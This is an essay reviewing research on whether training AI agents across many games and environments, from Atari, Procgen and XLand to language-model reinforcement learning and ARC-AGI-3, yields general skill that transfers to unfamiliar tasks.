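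Four games are a small sample, and the researchers deliberately chose games that the agents could often win. They also noted that some comparisons held under every condition. For example, the sample tree-search agent always ranked above a sample evolutionary agent. But the original ranking clearly depended on features that all the competition's games shared, such as actions that always worked as intended. Writing new secret games for every event could not expose this dependence, because the new games ran on the same engine.

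The structure of the rewards also mattered. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) presents games in which the most tempting early rewards lead the player away from the highest total score. In DeceptiCoins, the player chooses between two paths, and a wall then closes behind them. The path with coins close by is worth less overall. In SisterSaviour, killing a hostage earns two points and rescuing one earns one point, but only a player who rescues all three can defeat the enemy, which is worth 14.

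Nothing in these games is hidden, and an agent with unlimited time to search would find the best strategy. Every agent tested fell into several of the traps, though which ones varied by agent. Perez-Liebana and colleagues add that the agents ranked significantly differently on these games than in the competition. An agent that looks only a short way ahead may do well in games where nearby rewards usually lead in the right direction, so a suite made up mostly of such games will not reveal the limitation.

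The choice of games can therefore favour one type of algorithm, as *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems* (2018) warns. It proposes measuring how well each game distinguishes between agents and using the most informative ones. Randomness within the games also makes agents harder to compare. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) still uses the collection as a test case for choosing the best agent from a limited number of trials, because scores vary so much and running every agent many times on every game takes so long.

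### NetHack and Procgen

A 2021 competition used a single game, NetHack, which generates a new dungeon of around 50 levels for each game. The player must explore the dungeon, retrieve an amulet and escape with it. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had separate strategies for exploring, fighting, healing and eating, with rules for when one should interrupt another. Its median score of 5,300 was nearly three times that of the best entry to use a neural network. That entry used the network for fighting and hand-written rules for almost everything else.

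No agent came close to winning the game. AutoAscend set a record score for the platform, but it was only slightly above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score. Some agents stayed on the top level of the dungeon, where weak characters survive longer. This could protect their median score, which decided the ranking when no agent won, but it didn't bring them any closer to the amulet.

Hambro and colleagues suggest that programmers could easily write down what they knew about the game, while learning agents had to discover long strategies from rare rewards. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) followed this up by recording which strategies AutoAscend chose and training networks to imitate it. Their best network improved on earlier ones by 127% when it learned only from recordings, and by 25% when it could also practise in the game. Larger networks and more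 data alone did not close the gap with the hand-written programs.

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition that came closer to isolating the effect of variety. It used Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and four games that the organisers kept secret. Teams submitted training code, which the organisers used to train a new agent on each game for eight million steps. No agent carried experience from one game to another, so the secret games tested whether a learning method worked on games the teams had not seen.

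In the generalisation track, each agent trained on 200 levels of a game and then played 1,000 randomly chosen levels. The organisers scaled the scores from about 0 to 1, where 1 is roughly the maximum possible. Their PPO baseline scored 0.200. The winning team scored 0.608 with a newer algorithm that makes more use of each piece of experience. The runner-up scored 0.529 with ordinary PPO, after searching extensively for better settings and adding a standard penalty on large network weights. These changes closed about four-fifths of the gap between the baseline and the winner.

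A second track allowed the same number of steps but set no limit on the number of training levels. All ten finalists scored higher there, and the winning team reached 0.768. The baseline rose from 0.200 to 0.370. Much of this improvement probably came from more varied practice, but finalists could submit different code for each track, so the scores alone do not show how much.

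## Controlled experiments on how much variety transfer needs

An experimenter, unlike a competition organiser, can hold the algorithm, network and training time constant and change only the tasks. In the clearest such experiments, agents trained on a few hundred levels of a simple game failed on many new levels of the same game. Agents trained on thousands of levels, or in one case more than 100,000, did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Nearly all of these agents learned without a language model, so the figures describe an earlier generation of agents.

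### The generalisation gap

Suppose an agent with policy $\pi$ trains on $N$ levels, $\ell_1$ to $\ell_N$, which a program has drawn at random from all the levels $D$ that it can generate. If $R(\pi,\ell)$ is the agent's average score on level $\ell$, the generalisation gap is

$$G(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi,\ell_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim D}\big[R(\pi,\ell)\big]$$

The first term is the average score on the training levels and the second is the expected score on new ones. An agent that solves 99% of its training levels and 67% of new levels has a gap of 32 points. An agent that fails every level has a gap of zero, so researchers usually report both scores.

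An agent can earn the same training reward by learning a rule that works on every level, such as jumping when a pit is near, or by learning separately what to do on each level. Separate solutions are easy to store when there are only a handful of levels. Each additional level of the same game gives the agent more to store, unless it has learned the general rule.

Adding more games doesn't put the same pressure on the agent. Unrelated games look different, so a network can tell them apart and learn separate habits for each. If each game has only a few levels, the agent can also memorise them. According to Balla and colleagues, the General Video Game AI collection had more than 180 games with at least five levels each. At five levels per game, that is about 900 levels, fewer than agents turned out to need for a single game.

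### CoinRun and the mazes

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured the gap between training and test performance with CoinRun, a simplified game in the style of Sonic. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and the coin is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could make as many as they wanted and keep the test levels separate.

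They trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million steps each. Eight had a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million in total. Over the same number of episodes, an agent with 100 levels would play each of them some 20,000 times. The researchers then tested the agents on unseen levels without letting them learn any further. They ran the experiment with the small network that DQN had used and again with a deeper one. These are the percentages of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions:

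| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, the deeper network did no better on new levels than the small one. When trained on 4,000, it scored about 2 points lower on new levels than on its training levels, while the small network still scored 12 points lower. The deeper network therefore helped only when there was enough variety to learn from.

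The number of levels required also depended on the game. In RandomMazes, the agent searches for the exit of a maze up to 25 cells wide but sees only a nine-by-nine patch around itself, so it has to remember where it has been. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, reported a sizeable gap between performance on familiar and new mazes even with 20,000 training mazes. The detailed results show that agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of familiar mazes and 87% of new ones. The gap fell to 6 points with 32,000 training mazes and disappeared with 128,000.

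So the gap at 20,000 was due to a shortage of mazes, and the algorithm could close it with more. The gap fell below one point at 8,000 levels in CoinRun but only at 64,000 in RandomMazes, a strikingly large number for a game with such simple rules. Nobody could have predicted either number from the rules, and a designer who chose 10,000 levels for both games would have tested general skill fairly in CoinRun but mostly failed to test it in RandomMazes.

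A harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, has larger levels with several coins. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on unlimited levels scored about 16 in both training and testing, so enough variety also raised training scores. Cobbe and colleagues think the mix of easy and hard levels acted as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels helped with others.

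They also looked for ways to improve generalisation from 500 CoinRun levels. Masking random patches of the screen helped, as did penalising large network weights. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped most, probably because it led the agent into situations that a fixed routine would never reach. Balla and colleagues also found that randomness improved generalisation in their games, although too much of it prevented agents from learning at all.

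### Procgen

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment on a wider scale in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They introduced the 16 Procgen games, including a revised CoinRun, and trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each. Small training sets produced large gaps in almost every game, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

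Each agent learned only one game, so these results show, for each of the 16 games, that an agent needs many levels of that game. They do not show whether practice at one game helps with another.

To put scores from different games on one scale, the researchers estimated the score an agent could get trivially by training one that could not see the screen. In CoinRun, this blind agent got half the maximum reward. That makes the earlier result, in which agents trained on 100 levels solved 67% of new ones, look less impressive. If a blind agent would also have solved about half the levels in the original version, those agents had made up only about a third of the difference between blind and perfect play.

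Another experiment imitated Atari by giving agents their levels in a fixed order. Each episode began on the first level, continued to the next when the agent succeeded, and ended when it failed. Agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got beyond the twentieth. Their rising scores looked like progress, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game as a whole. Tests in the original order alone would not have revealed this.

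Variety also made rewards easier to find. In eight of the games, the researchers trained a PPO agent on a single level chosen for its difficulty. The agent scored zero in all eight after 200 million steps, because an untrained agent almost never reached the reward by chance. A large set of levels includes some easy enough to solve by luck, and the agent can build on those. Karpathy's remedy for rare rewards was a pretrained model, whereas Procgen's designers relied on levels of varying difficulty.

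An agent trained on thousands of levels from one generator may still be unprepared for levels from elsewhere. Cobbe and colleagues cite an experiment by Niels Justesen and others in which success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator produced the training levels. The second term in the formula for the gap has the same limitation, since it covers only levels that the generator could have produced.

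### Changing the Atari games slightly

Atari games have fixed levels, so researchers could not run the CoinRun experiment on them. But they could train an agent on the usual game and then alter the game slightly.

Machado and colleagues tested whether the benchmark could distinguish playing from memorising. They used an algorithm called the Brute, which records every sequence of actions it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. It does not interpret the picture. In an earlier evaluation, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

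The researchers called the randomness they added to the controls "sticky actions". When the agent chooses action $a$ at step $t$, the game executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 0.75 \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.25 \end{cases}$$

so that a quarter of the time it repeats the previous action instead. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the delay at the next step. For one that replays a recording, the errors accumulate. A sequence in which the action changes 20 times would run exactly on schedule about once in 315 attempts.

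| Game | Brute, original version | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original version | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on the original benchmark. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell by 96% in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while DQN's scores changed far less, evidently because DQN was responding to what was on the screen. In the other three games in the experiment, the Brute scored lower than DQN even without sticky actions.

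That result could easily be taken to mean that DQN had learned to play the games in a general sense. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested this with the alternative modes that Atari's programmers had built into many cartridges to give players more variety. They trained DQN on the default version of four games for 50 million frames and then had it play other versions without further learning. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch on each version. The figures are averages over five runs:

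| Version of the game | Agent trained on the default version | Agent trained on this version |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic, including buses | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Breakout, bricks invisible until hit | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, shields move from side to side | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Hero, starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Going up while avoiding the cars works in every version, and DQN scored 31.4 on the default one. Its score fell by half when the only change was that some cars sped up and slowed down. The researchers also tested the agent at intervals during training. In the versions with heavier traffic, its score first rose along with its default score, then fell as further training specialized the agent to the default game, where its score kept improving.

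The two studies therefore detected different kinds of memorisation. Sticky actions exposed an algorithm that had stored a sequence of button presses. DQN had not stored a sequence, but its responses depended on the particular speeds and pictures of the game it had trained on, and the small timing errors introduced by sticky actions did not reveal that. Cobbe and colleagues similarly criticise sticky actions for repeatedly leaving the agent in nearly the same situations.

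Some of what DQN had learned was still reusable. Farebrother and colleagues trained it on the default games with methods that discourage memorisation, then trained it on each new version for another 50 million frames. In Freeway with heavier traffic it reached 25.4, while an agent trained only on that version for 100 million frames reached 7.5. Before the further training, the pretrained agent scored 5.8 in the heavier traffic, so a test that allowed no further training would have shown only part of the transfer. On a version of Hero that starts at a still later level, the pretrained agent scored lower than one trained from scratch.

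### How five games can stand in for 57

A long list of games might be expected to compensate for the narrowness of each one. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, measured how much information the standard list of 57 Atari games really contained. They collected published results for 62 algorithms and rescaled each score so that random play was 0 and human play was 100. They then searched for the five games that best predicted an algorithm's median score over the whole list. If $z_i$ is the rescaled score on game $i$, the prediction has the form

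$$\phi(\text{median}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{5} c_i\,\phi(z_i), \qquad \phi(z) = \log_{10}\big(1 + \max(0,z)\big)$$

where the weights $c_i$ come from fitting the published results. The logarithm stops a few games with enormous scores from dominating the fit.

The best five were Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. Together they explained 98.4% of the variation in the log-transformed median, and estimates based on them were usually within about 10% of the true median. Name This Game alone explained 86.4%, more than the 75.6% explained by the seven games used in the first DQN paper. Ten well-chosen games explained 80% of the variation in the individual scores across all 57 games.

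The predictions were somewhat worse for a paper outside the original data, with an average error of 18.9%. The error fell to 6.7% when the researchers compared each algorithm with the best one in the same paper, and only two of the four algorithms swapped places in the ranking.

The list was therefore highly redundant for comparing algorithms. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, the most closely correlated pair, have similar rules and differ mainly in their graphics, so a researcher learned little more from running both than from running one. The algorithms generally learned each game separately, so the correlation shows only that an algorithm good at learning one tends to be good at learning the other. An agent trained on Alien might still be hopeless at Ms. Pac-Man.

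The five games also miss some abilities. They predict poorly how an algorithm will do on games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must explore for a long time before earning anything. In Skiing, the whole score comes at the end of the run, and algorithms that did well on Alien tended to do worse on it. These unusual games were the ones that added information, but the median score gave them almost no weight, since an algorithm can fail completely on a handful of games without changing the median. Aitchison and colleagues prove that no score based on part of a suite can detect every improvement, because two algorithms may differ only on a game that was left out.

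### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

DeepMind produced the best evidence that a large enough range of tasks can lead to broad skill. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds of ramps, platforms and coloured objects, along with games to play in them. Each player's goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or staying out of an opponent's sight. There are more than $10^{37}$ possible two-player games, not counting the different worlds.

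The final agent earned some reward on 95% of 11,746 held-out tasks. The researchers found the rest to be impossible, for instance because the agent would have had to make its opponent pick something up. Earning some reward is an easy standard, since the agent only had to meet its goal at one of 900 time steps. The result on 42 tasks the researchers wrote by hand is more informative. These included Capture the Flag and hide and seek, neither of which the agent had played in training. On average, the agent met its goal for 585 of the 900 steps, which is at least 65% of the best possible score.

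The agent also coped with at least one situation that the generator never produced in training. In a world with no ramp to the upper floor, it threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. The researchers acknowledge that the agent may just have been moving objects around until something worked.

Variety alone was not enough to produce this agent, because most randomly generated tasks were too easy or too hard to teach it anything. DeepMind therefore tried out each candidate task and used it for training only if the agent did clearly better than random play but had not yet mastered it. When the researchers removed only this filter, the agent's score at the tenth percentile of tasks, a measure of how it does on its weaker ones, fell by about 65%. New agents trained with neither the filter nor a special reward for exploration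 learned nothing useful.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team took the idea further in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) by adding rules that change what objects do. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some of the rules are hidden, so the agent, called AdA, has to experiment. It gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and remembers the earlier ones. Training on many such tasks taught AdA to learn new ones using only its memory, with its network weights fixed.

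AdA adapted to unseen tasks within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players. In training it had at most six attempts at a task, which total no more than 1,800 steps. On Sonic, agents were still well below people after a million steps of practice on each new level. The games are too different to compare directly, but AdA clearly adapted to new tasks in a way that agents from the period of Universe could not.

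The team named three ingredients: a vast, smoothly varying range of tasks, a network with a large memory, and a curriculum that favours tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. Performance improved with network size, memory length and task richness. An ordinary recurrent network, the usual choice for such work, could not adapt in this environment.

XLand is a counterexample to the view that reinforcement learning can produce only narrow specialists, but it lends less support to the original case for Universe. All its tasks have the same controls and physics and use a small set of shapes and colours, and DeepMind designed the games so that small changes to one would change its difficulty only slightly. In these respects XLand resembles one game with an enormous number of levels, although its goals and rules vary far more than CoinRun's. AdA's success therefore does not show that an agent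 could have learned general skills from Universe's collection of about a thousand separate programs with little in common.

### Gato

A year after XLand, DeepMind tried a collection much more like Universe. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks with different kinds of observations and actions. They converted recorded data from all the tasks, including text, into one format and trained Gato on it much like a language model. Afterwards the same weights could handle all the tasks.

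This was an advance on DQN, which needed a new network for every Atari game. But a large network may simply have room for hundreds of separate skills, so the number of tasks an agent can perform isn't evidence of transfer. To show transfer, researchers have to compare how well the agent learns a new task with and without training on other tasks.

Later work provided little evidence of transfer between very different tasks. *RoboCat* (2023) applied Gato's training procedure to robot arms, with 240 tasks in the main training and 13 more for fine-tuning. Each new real-world task still required 100 to 1,000 demonstrations by a person operating the robot. RoboCat's tasks were also much more alike than Gato's. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024), which introduced another generalist agent, said that such systems might generalise across domains, but that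 no known work "actually demonstrates this transfer".

### Which kind of variety mattered

The number of training levels has the strongest experimental support as a factor in transfer. In CoinRun and Procgen, researchers increased it while keeping the algorithm and training time the same, and scores on new levels rose across many games. Larger networks also helped, but in CoinRun they could not make up for a shortage of levels. In XLand, task selection was essential, because the agent gained little from a vast supply of tasks until it was given suitable ones. Memory was equally essential for AdA.

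The evidence on prior data is thinner. Farebrother and colleagues tested four games and showed that training on one version of a game could speed up learning on another version of the same game. Gato combined a large network, recorded data, text and hundreds of tasks, so its results cannot show what any one of them contributed.

None of these experiments directly tested the idea behind Universe, that adding more kinds of games would force an agent to learn something general. A direct test would train some agents on ten games and others on a thousand, with the same total number of levels, and then test them all on a game they had never seen. The existing results suggest that the thousand-game agents would do poorly if they had only a few levels of each game. They don't show what would happen with thousands of levels of each game, which no suite of the period could supply.

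## Whether breadth transfers once agents start from a language model

AI companies now do something close to what Universe's builders planned by training one model in thousands of environments, but they start with a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. Karpathy told Patel that agents needed the language model first. Recent evidence supports him on one important point, that a pretrained model succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work. Training in some environments can also raise the model's scores in others. But adding environments does not reliably help, and training in only one can make a model worse in others.

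### From text to tool use

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model. After pretraining on text, DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train specialist copies of the model for six areas, including mathematics, coding and web search, and uses their output as training examples for a single model. That model then goes through one more round of reinforcement learning on all the areas together, because a model trained on them one after another tends to forget the earlier ones.

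In an agent task, the model works with tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter until it submits an answer, which a program or another model grades. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the average for the group:

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)$$

Suppose two of eight attempts pass and earn 1 point each. The average is 0.25, so the passes get an advantage of 0.75 and the failures get −0.25. The algorithm makes the steps in the passes more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, just as Universe's agents learned nothing from a web form they never completed.

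Pretraining does not always prevent this. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study at Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, in simulated environments. In SciWorld, a text-based laboratory, its success rate stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning. The researchers had to show it expert demonstrations first, which raised the rate to 18%, and reinforcement learning then added 20 points. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the model made no meaningful progress when it received the board as a grid of symbols, but it learned when given each object's coordinates instead.

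### DeepSeek's synthetic environments

DeepSeek used about 85,000 agent tasks. Most involved real tools: 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 coding tasks and 5,908 problems to solve in a Python notebook. The other 4,417, about 5% of the total, came from 1,827 environments that an AI agent had built.

To build one, the agent started with a category, such as planning a trip, and collected data from the internet into a database. It wrote functions for looking things up in the database, then a simple task, a solution and a program to check the solution. The solution could use only those functions and could not read the database directly. The agent then made the task harder in stages, adding functions as needed. One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel or restaurant, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. A suitable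 plan is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

To test whether these environments taught anything general, DeepSeek took a version of the model from before the last round of reinforcement learning and trained it only on the synthetic tasks. It compared the result with the starting model and with an earlier release whose reinforcement learning for agent tasks had covered only search and code. The tests were τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which require a model to use external software. None of their environments or tools had appeared in the reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the synthetic tasks substantially improved all three scores, while training on search and code did not.

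This is the closest anyone has come to showing that the plan for Universe was right. The synthetic environments contained an average of only 2.4 tasks each, whereas agents without pretraining had needed thousands of levels of a single game. Pretraining probably explains much of the difference, since a model that can already read "get all hotels by city" does not have to learn from rewards what the function does.

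The environments also had far more in common than Universe's games. In all of them, the model read text, called functions and submitted a structured answer, and the three tests rewarded much the same routine. DeepSeek did not compare 1,827 environments with, say, 50 while holding the number of tasks constant, so its result shows that this practice transfers to other tool-use tasks, but not how much the number of environments contributed.

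### More environments or better ones

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticizes researchers for using "environment scaling" to mean several things: collecting more attempts in a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with different rules. Only the last tests the idea behind Universe.

*RLVE* (2025) provides evidence for that idea. It introduces 400 environments that each generate unlimited problems, check the answers, and make the problems harder as the model improves. Training on more environments consistently improved the model's performance in environments left out of training. The environments were reasoning exercises rather than long tasks with tools, and their unlimited supply of problems avoided the shortage of levels that had held back earlier agents.

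*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar benefit on a smaller scale. A Llama model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four coding environments did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. But the synthetic problems differed from the real ones in more than variety, so variety alone may not explain the better results.

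A more sceptical result comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*. They assembled 200 environments that a model sees as images and trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text. With the total computing budget fixed, performance fluctuated as they added environments and sometimes fell. They then chose 30 environments with a procedure that scores each candidate $e$ against the set $S$ already chosen:

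$$\text{Gain}(e \mid S) = \lambda_1\,\text{NewCoverage} - \lambda_2\,\text{Redundancy} - \lambda_3\,\text{Conflict}$$

Coverage counts abilities that the chosen environments do not yet require, such as identifying the position of a target. Redundancy is the candidate's similarity to an environment already chosen. Conflict measures whether training on the two would push the network's weights in opposite directions. These are the scores on held-out environments, as success rates for one-step tasks and scaled rewards for longer ones:

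| Training environments | Smaller model, one step | Smaller model, many steps | Larger model, one step | Larger model, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| Full pool | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 sampled across categories | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 chosen by the procedure | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

The 30 chosen environments beat the full pool in every column. Without the conflict term, the smaller model's average gain on held-out environments fell from 40.3% to 2.8%, so avoiding interference seems to have mattered more than the number of environments. The full pool was at a disadvantage, though, because the fixed budget allowed much less training on each environment. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training on some of them may have been incomplete.

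They also provide the best experimental support for Karpathy's point about representation. They made a text version of a set of environments, with the same rules, and compared one model trained on all of them with separate models trained on each. On average, the shared model scored 1.3% lower than the separate models with text and 10.7% lower with images. Universe's agents saw only images and had no pretraining to help interpret them.

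### When practice in one environment hurts the others

Liu and colleagues studied transfer by training in one environment at a time and testing in the rest. Besides Sokoban and SciWorld, they used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, an online store. All the models in this table started from the version that had seen demonstrations. The figures are success rates in per cent:

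| Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every model improved greatly in its own environment and got worse in the other three. Unlike an agent trained from scratch on Space Invaders, a language model starts with some ability at many tasks, and narrow training can erode it.

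Apparent similarity between environments poorly predicted which training would do the least harm. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving and manipulating objects in rooms, yet training in ALFWorld reduced the SciWorld score more than training in Sokoban did. The researchers suggest that training preserves other skills better when the environment requires long plans and contains a lot of information to sort through. They tested the effect of more information by adding irrelevant details to the text of three environments during training. This raised the combined scores elsewhere by 6% to 33%, though eight of the nine scores remained below the starting model's. Masking parts of the screen had similarly helped agents in CoinRun.

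These were small models, each trained in only one environment, so the experiment does not show that broad training would cause the same losses. By contrast, *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) found that training models of 4 billion and 30 billion parameters to solve problems inside a general-purpose computer sandbox improved their results across several fields, even when they answered without the sandbox. Practice with the sandbox may have carried over because a computer with files and programs is useful for many kinds of work.

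### Unfamiliar games

Language models can also attempt games they have had no specific practice on. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, uses new turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* dates the test's release to March 2026 and counts 135 games, divided into public, semi-private and fully private sets.

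The first results were poor. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the semi-private games. In one common failure, a model correctly learned an action's local effect but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked.

OpenAI's next generation did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that Astra decides to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The difference was largest when Astra had little time to reason:

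| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An evaluator who used the standard scaffold at low effort would have seen a model that could barely play, but the same model could solve almost everything with a better memory. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. In a third scaffold, which let it run code, it wrote programs to search for good moves and built its own models of the games, the kind of simulator that the organisers of the General Video Game AI competition had given to planning agents.

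ARC Prize regards this as progress towards generalisation but does not call Astra a general intelligence. The games are deterministic, with fixed rules and a definite end, unlike much real activity.

The old competition's games have a language-model version too. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, converted 118 of them into text maps with the rules in plain English. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, won about 10% of its games and never won on 477 of 540 levels. The researchers then gave nine models five tries at each of five levels in six games. These are some of the win rates, in per cent:

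| Agent | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | Sokoban, generated | Sokoban, human-designed | Zelda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 0 | 96 | 68 | 4 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 28 | 0 | 60 | 56 | 24 | 64 |
| PPO | 64 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| OLETS, with the simulator | 100 | 56 | 68 | 24 | 0 | 76 |

Gemini 3 Flash matched or beat OLETS, the former competition winner, in four of the six games. The comparison is not quite fair to either, since the language model could read the rules and OLETS could simulate its moves. All nine language models scored zero on Boulderdash, which combines a puzzle with fast-moving enemies. But the newest of the nine were Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose quickly, so the zeros are weak evidence of how current models would do.

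Scaffolding had mixed effects here. When Li and colleagues let six models see earlier moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate in Aliens rose from 16% to 64%, while o3-mini's win rate in generated Sokoban fell from 52% to 16%. They report that none of the effects remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Sutskever's objection

In 2016, Sutskever hoped that Universe would yield general-purpose algorithms. By November 2025, when he was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, he was less optimistic about the new environments. He told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models do remarkably well on difficult tests yet make mistakes that are hard to reconcile with their scores. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

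His explanation starts with how developers choose training data. In pretraining they use nearly all the text they can get, but in reinforcement learning they have to choose which environments to build. They want good test scores when the model is released, so they take inspiration from the tests, perhaps without intending to. If the model generalises poorly, its scores rise much more than its ability to do other work.

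Sutskever compared the model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. A second student practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because that student relied less on practice for the contest. On this view, adding environments trains the model on more tasks without fixing its poor transfer to new ones. Patel suggested that the real task might be to find a method that learns from one environment and improves at something else.

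The argument doesn't require cheating or leaked answers. It predicts that training will help most on tasks that resemble the training environments and less as tasks become more different. Results from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, fit that prediction. It trained a Qwen model on simulated office work and measured these gains, in percentage points:

| Test | Gain |
|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the same collection | 17.3 |
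| Toolathlon, a test of long tasks with many tools | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4, a test of function calling | 3.5 |

The largest gain on an outside test was on Toolathlon, and Surge AI calls its training collection "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon". The company says it did not train on the test itself, but it evidently designed the environments with the test in mind. The tests also differ in difficulty and room for improvement, so the sizes of the gains are only a rough guide to how far the skills transferred.

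Still, all three outside scores rose, which would be unexpected if a strong version of Sutskever's argument were true. In another experiment, Surge AI trained a model on documents, spreadsheets and web research, with no coding tasks, and the model's scores on software-engineering tests improved. Together with the DeepSeek, RLVE and sandbox results, this improvement makes it hard to argue that reinforcement learning teaches only the tasks in the training set. All of these gains are compatible with Sutskever's weaker claim that models generalise much less well than people.

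### What has changed since Universe

Two problems that Universe's builders wanted to solve have eased. Rewards are less rare because a pretrained model can usually complete some tasks before reinforcement learning begins, and developers can filter out the tasks it never solves. Astra's results show that agents also no longer have to start each new game from nothing.

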